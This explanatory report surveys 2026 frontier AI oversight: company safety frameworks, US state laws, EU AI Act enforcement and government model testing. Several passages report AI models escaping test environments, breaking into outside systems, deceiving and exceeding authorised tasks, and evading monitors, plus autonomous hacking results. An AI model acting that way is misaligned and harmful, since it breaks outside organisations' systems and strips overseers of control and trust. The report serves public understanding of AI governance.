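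In exchange, the 2026 versions required more disclosure. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and grade its own progress against public goals. An April revision gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. The July revision required the company to disclose each redaction, but it guaranteed access to the complete reports for at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance.

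OpenAI has also loosened its safety framework in some ways and tightened its practice in others. The April 2025 version of the framework stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger and added the clause about rivals. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then postponed its largest planned training run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used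 in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

Google has mostly added to its framework since publishing the first version in May 2024. The 2026 edition introduced the tracked levels and a higher security standard, and merged the rules on misalignment with those on automated research.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

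OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes rules under which a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back to allow more time to meet its standards. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence slows releases, but said it gives the company more confidence when it goes ahead.

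The escape that made OpenAI pause its training happened on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

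OpenAI's delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop a finished or nearly finished product on safety grounds, at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that published thresholds guide such decisions, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception. The framework treats alignment as one of the safeguards, so an outsider could not have worked out from it how much deception would be too much. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with a Critical rating for cyberattacks and a High rating for self-improvement. Customers and governments have to rely largely on the company's judgment that the later model was good enough.

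### What California and New York require

Two American states have turned parts of this practice into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risks from internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

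SB 53 therefore lets the state penalize a company for violating its own safety framework, but the company still decides what the framework says. The state does not set the risk threshold, approve the framework or license the model's release. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

A company's legally enforceable framework may also differ from its better-known voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU but still bases its own approach on the Preparedness Framework. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI says its internal practices sometimes go further than the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Breaking a voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach California law, though making a false statement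 about the policy could.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and under later amendments its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and requires developers to publish a framework, as California does. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

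A federal law could still override both state laws. Lotz reported at the end of November that debate continued in Washington over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to. The EU's code also requires a safety framework from the companies that sign it, and gives a regulator a larger role in handling it than the state laws do.

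### Should a company set its own limits?

The best argument for company frameworks is that developers know their own models well. They can test a model during training, watch their own staff use it, and see exactly which safeguards fail. They can also change their tests quickly. Anthropic dropped its requirement to fix tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each change. A regulator that wrote detailed tests into law in 2024 would have had trouble keeping them relevant through 2026.

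Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practice can spread, because once one developer adopts a careful policy, job candidates and customers start asking its competitors for the same. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The spread of frameworks gives this some support. GovAI traces part of the basis for the Californian, New York and European rules to such company documents, so voluntary practice did contribute to law. Caution may not always be expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, found that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

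Critics object that the same company sets the limit, interprets it and can rewrite it. The record since 2024 supports them on all three points. The three frameworks track different dangers. Words such as "sufficiently" and "strong argument" leave the judgment to the people who want to launch the product. Anthropic withdrew its firmest promise before it had been tested. Nolan also describes growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

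Companies have sometimes reported inconvenient findings even when they had the discretion to avoid them. Anthropic narrowed its automated-research threshold in July, then declared the narrower threshold met four months later. OpenAI gave its model the worst possible cyber rating.

Developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason for them to run many of the tests and design the safeguards, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should have to accept, and they have a large financial interest in that decision. Anthropic concedes much of this. Its policy states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A government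 could adopt those requirements without writing any technical tests, provided that someone outside the company had the authority to reject the company's conclusions.

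## Risk assessment required by European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to demand evidence from developers, test their models and fine them for breaking the rules. Developers still write their own risk thresholds, but they now have to justify them to the AI Office, which does not have to accept them.

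### Duties for models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model for authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. A developer that publishes a model under a free licence is exempt from some of the basic duties but not from these four.

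The Act leaves most of the detail open, including which tests to run and how likely a disaster has to be for the risk to be too high. European standards bodies would normally supply such detail, but as Soder and Prović point out, they can take years. The AI Office instead had thirteen experts lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, which took eleven months and drew comments from more than 1,000 participants.

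### The compute threshold and how to estimate it

Regulators cannot test every model for dangerous abilities to find out which rules apply, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the strict category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

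A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about the length of a short word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

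Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the strict rules apply. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text comes out below it:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer of the smaller model could train it on about 24 trillion tokens before crossing the line.

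The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The legal total is cumulative, so it includes this later training, but outsiders will find that hard to estimate. The total excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, even though a model can often solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in ten seconds.

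Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on its design. In models known as mixtures of experts, only a fraction of the parameters process any one token. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active at a time, the training in the first example takes only about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, for instance by training a small model on the answers of a large one. A fixed threshold can therefore still cover models that were impressive two years ago but miss a newer, more capable one.

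The Act provides some ways to correct the compute threshold's errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the stricter category or change the threshold. Using compute also has a large practical advantage because developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly where a model will fall before training starts, when its abilities can't yet be tested.

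### What a company does under the Code

The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure for meeting the four duties. The table lists the deadlines that matter most for a release.

| Step | What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, or will | Within two weeks of knowing |
| Framework | Finishes its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
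| Access to the framework | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy | Within five business days of finishing it |
| Full assessment | Completes it and judges the risks acceptable | Before release |
| Model report | Sends it to the AI Office | By release, with some room for delay |
| Review | Checks whether the framework is adequate and whether staff follow it | At least once a year after release |

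The duty to notify the Commission about large models comes from the AI Act itself, so it also applies to companies that have not signed the Code of Practice. Developers plan their computing far ahead, so the Commission should often hear about a model while it is still in training.

The framework is the same kind of document that companies promised in Seoul, with more required content. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, the developer must say when it will run tests and who is responsible for each risk. It must also forecast when its models will pass the highest level of danger they have reached so far, and explain how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions. The forecast can help a regulator with limited staff prepare for a dangerous capability before it arrives.

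**Risk identification.** The developer lists possible dangers, using its own records, past incidents and official guidance. The list must include four that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. This requirement fills some gaps in companies' voluntary frameworks, such as those in Anthropic's on cyberattacks and in OpenAI's on persuasion. The developer then writes scenarios for how each danger could cause harm.

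Developers run lighter, often automated tests of a model at points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. The full assessment before release is much broader. It can include attacks on the model by specialists, simulations, and experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Testers must also look for unexpected abilities. The developer then uses the results to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It may express these estimates in words instead of numbers, which is probably realistic because there are no good statistics on, for example, AI-assisted pandemics.

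The developer compares the results of its assessment with the acceptance criteria in its own framework. These criteria must be measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that no model has yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, users may find a way around the safeguards, and new abilities may appear after the assessment. For example, if tests suggest that a model is almost able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer with a sensible margin would treat it as already able to do so. A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

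Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and releasing it to a few customers first. The developer also has to protect the model's parameters from theft. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", and allows less only if a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard should rise as the field improves, although it depends on what the industry is doing.

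A signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators before release, in addition to testing the model itself. It can do without them if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become common, since few organisations can do this work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the subject.

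Outside research continues after release, when the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safety restrictions. The developer also promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and handle their findings responsibly. It can ask them to delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer if early publication would seriously increase the risk.

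The **model report** brings together the risk assessment, the safeguards, the outside evaluations and the reasons for going ahead. The Code also requires it to specify how the developer intends the model to behave, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains. The AI Office can use this specification to tell whether a model that behaves badly is doing what its developer intended.

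Published descriptions differ on when the report is due. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the international law firm Latham & Watkins, says before release, while Soder and Prović say at release or shortly afterwards. Both descriptions fit the Code, which requires the report by the time the model goes on the market but lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report first. Customers can therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the regulator sees its complete risk assessment.

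The developer must update the report when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model. It must keep its records for at least ten years, but it needs to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code's procedures. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the Code consistently.

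A company that signs the Code can still be fined. According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Office will consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the size of a fine, and it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every measure immediately. That leniency mattered most during the first year, although the AI Office had no enforcement powers then.

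Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list has since shrunk to 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

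Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

These companies are still subject to the Act if they offer their models in the EU, and they must explain to the AI Office how their own measures comply with it. The AI Office may expect measures close to those in the Code, but Latham & Watkins note that holding these companies to its exact text would make a voluntary document compulsory. A company that finds it too much trouble to justify its own measures can sign the Code later, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing.

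### What the AI Office can do

The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their leading models so quickly that this extra time mostly benefits older ones.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" when assessing compliance and clearing up questions, according to guidance described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It held these talks throughout the first year and expected them to continue, perhaps more intensively, once it had its new powers. This approach suits rules that nobody has applied before, and engineers will probably explain more in a meeting than lawyers will in a formal reply. However, the public cannot see what the AI Office asked for or which problems it chose not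 to pursue.

If talks fail, the Office can turn to four articles of the Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the parameters, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the rule on logging, because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

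Finding independent experts may be harder than getting access. The Commission must consider any contract an expert had with a developer in the previous twelve months. The regulation does not automatically exclude Apollo Research and METR, but the Commission would have to explain why their on-site work at OpenAI did not compromise their independence.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, and the company can use it to offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

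Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete information, or for refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

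People outside the Commission can prompt it to act. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Whistleblowers can also use a secure channel, which could matter a great deal because much of the evidence is inside the companies. But Soder and Prović warn that the EU law protecting whistleblowers probably does not cover employees in the United States, where most of the signatories' frontier work takes place.

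### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

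More than 30 companies received requests, according to Cornelißen. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to a news site that week but did not name the companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients of the EU's information requests. Zhang Ying's Huxiu commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), names both, along with Google. Cornelißen, writing ten days later, found that the Commission had not confirmed this and that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

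By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. The investigation covers OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. If this is right, the Office moved from dialogue to formal powers within about ten weeks of acquiring them, which is fairly quick for a new regulator.

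Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. This is an engineering question about a known failure, and a description of a company's general policies would not answer it well.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. By early December it had not announced a fine, proceedings towards one, or an order to withdraw a model. An information request is a formal use of the Commission's powers, but it does not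 establish that a company broke the law.

### Control over release

An AI developer does not need a public authority's permission to release a model in the EU, whereas a drug company cannot sell a new medicine there until an authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The AI developer carries out the risk assessment itself, decides that the risk is acceptable, releases the model and sends its report to the AI Office. The AI Office does not have to reply, and its silence does not mean that it approves.

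The company's assessment still has legal consequences, and they go further than in California. The duty to reduce systemic risk under EU law does not depend on any company document. If a developer sets a reckless threshold and follows it, the Commission can still conclude that the developer has broken Article 55. This gives companies a reason to be more careful before release, even if the Commission doesn't read the report until later.

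The July 2026 regulation also gives the Commission a power close to a veto. In urgent cases, it can prevent a model from reaching the market even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the measure.

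Using it in time would be difficult. A developer can finish its framework two weeks before release and take another five business days to share it, which may leave the AI Office about a week to review it. The framework sets out general procedures, and the model's test results come later, in the model report. So the Office would need to learn of the danger through its dialogues with the company, a whistleblower, or its own testing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They could examine a few worrying models closely, but probably not every new release.

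The Commission's authority is less certain over models not yet available to customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang argues that this leaves a serious gap, because the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing. Constantin reports that lawyers have raised the same objection to the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

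Article 55 can reasonably be read as applying before release. It requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and the mention of development would make little sense if the duty began only at release. Developers must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, usually well before anyone can buy it. Signatories have promised to assess risks throughout development in any case. But a court could read the exclusion more broadly than the Commission does, and the Commission's reading is hardest to defend for a model that its developer never intends to release. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually settle the question.

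For now, the EU system gives the regulator much better information than any voluntary arrangement and a credible way to punish a bad release decision afterwards, but much less influence over the decision while it is being made. There is no public sign, for example, that the AI Office had a part in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A licensing system would give regulators a say before release, but it would also make every powerful model wait for approval from a small evaluation unit, including the many models that are no more dangerous than those already on sale. A narrower change would require the full model report a few weeks before release for any model that enters a new tier of risk. The AI Office could then concentrate on the few releases where its power to intervene might matter.

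### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law also requires risk assessment, with a stronger emphasis on human rights. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

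States that join the convention must ensure that their public authorities, and private companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For all other private activity, including most of what frontier developers do, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". Negotiators needed this flexibility to keep countries with very different laws in the same treaty. A state could therefore join without placing any new duty on a company like OpenAI. The EU intends to rely on the AI Act.

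In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment), an optional method to help states and organisations assess the risks of AI systems. Under HUDERIA, a benefits office that wanted software to detect fraud, for example, would first look at the setting and decide whether the system needed a closer assessment. It would then consult the people affected, such as claimants who might wrongly lose their payments. Next, it would judge each possible harm by its seriousness, its likelihood, the number of people it could reach and how easy it would be to reverse. Finally, it would write a plan to prevent or repair the harm, and repeat the exercise as circumstances changed.

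This method works well for a system with a known purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model before release, because the developer does not know who will use it or for what. To deal with that problem, the EU's Code has developers start from a short list of catastrophes and assess whether the model could contribute to them. The two methods could complement each other, with the developer assessing the model under the Code and the benefits office assessing its own use of the model.

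The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception is more explicit than anything in the AI Act's definition, and it might well cover an agent that escapes a test and breaks into other people's private data. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, but it had not met this requirement a year after the ceremony in Vilnius.

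## Testing of models by government institutes

A government institute can test a frontier model itself instead of relying on the developer's account, provided the developer grants access. The British and American institutes have tested several leading models this way, some of them before release. Neither institute can demand access, as the European Commission can, or order a company to withhold a model from release.

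### The testing understanding at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group was smaller than the one that endorsed the summit's declaration, and it did not include China. The participants agreed that governments should have a role in testing the most capable models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify what should happen if a model did badly.

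Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at about the same time and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. It can warn ministers, advise a model's developer and publish its findings, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The Stack reports that AISI had reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found its reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the model had capabilities that could help it avoid detection by monitoring systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. About a day after that comment, OpenAI announced that customers would get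 the model within days.

One argument for not giving the institute a veto is that a company may be more willing to show unfinished models and internal tools to researchers than to an authority that could block its product. But companies can withdraw voluntary access, and they can also face political pressure to do so. The US government has asked companies to withhold models from Britain.

### How an institute tests a model before release

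The institute first needs an agreement with the developer. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety.

The developer then decides what kind of access to give, and this largely determines what the testers can find.

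| Access | What testers can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What a customer, or an attacker posing as one, could get from the model | Refusals can hide dangerous abilities |
| Version with safeguards switched off | What the model can do if somebody gets past its protections | Cannot show how safe the public version is |
| Internal reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test or considers deceiving somebody | The written reasoning may leave out the real cause of an action |
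| Weights (the trained parameters) | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it works | A leak would be very costly, so developers guard them closely |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, and its results show why testers need access to more than one version of a model. Developers usually train a model on sale to refuse dangerous requests, and add separate software called a classifier to block those the model doesn't refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version with full safeguards refused every request on one of the biology tests, but an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched the classifiers off. An evaluator with only the ordinary interface would have missed this, leaving the classifiers as the only protection. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the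 company supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without classifiers.

SecureBio has also published its timetable, a rare record of how long such work takes. It received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first gained access. AISI ran its cyber tests on the same model from 10 to 13 November.

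Those three weeks may be fairly generous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The paper also notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

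Testers use different methods for different dangers. For hacking, AISI sets short challenges in which a model must find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and longer exercises on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It tests safeguards separately, by trying to make the protected model help with something it should refuse. A model that does alarmingly well on the hacking tests can still be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards withstand these attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers an evaluation that tested both hacking ability and safeguards.

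Government testing can lead to quick fixes. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. An attack that combined them got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools unavailable to the public. This work has probably prevented some harm. It required no legal power, but it depends on the developer agreeing that the problem is worth fixing.

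The institutes do not always control how their results are published. AISI publishes some evaluations on its website, but developers can also include the findings in their own documents. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows AISI's evaluations of alignment and of monitorability (how well an observer can detect bad behaviour) as short parts of much longer chapters by OpenAI. In such a document, the company chooses the publication date and writes everything around the institute's findings, so a reader can't tell what the institute would have stressed in its own report.

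### The British and American institutes

The Commerce Department's institute opened under the same name as the British one. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and now has "Super Intelligence" in its title. Both institutes work through voluntary agreements with developers and are publicly funded, unlike auditors whom the developers pay.

CAISI has also tested models whose developers gave it no special access. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. Testers with the weights can run a model on their own computers for as long as they like and alter it as an attacker might, but they can only start after the model is released.

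The two institutes differ more in openness and in their distance from political leaders. AISI has published the design, results and limits of its main cyber tests. PBS News carried an Associated Press report in November 2026 that staff at the American centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that a test result was changed. Still, if White House officials supervised the testers, a company that wanted a favourable finding would have good reason to lobby them. AISI's independence from ministers is also limited, because its staff answer to a government department.

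The United States set up its main arrangement for testing models' hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. In an executive order of 2 June, the Trump administration asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order also set a deadline for a framework to test how well such models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials met the deadline and that the tests are voluntary.

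The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that an official gave no immediate details of how the government would score the models or report the results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

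The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under freedom-of-information law, and the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework contained, and that the records revealed it only "very partly". The government and the non-profit reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

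Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. Neither reason applies to the basic rules, such as which models qualify, how long the government has to test them, who sees the results and what officials do if a result is bad. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the framework gives the government real influence over release or only early access to models.

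### The December 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built.

AISI's earlier ranges were easier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The exercise has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a person about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

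The Last Ones contained a weak route that its designers had planted for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, so a model had to find its own way in. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The work took five months.

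AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out how capable the models were without them. The table combines the results that Constantin reports with those in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
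| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

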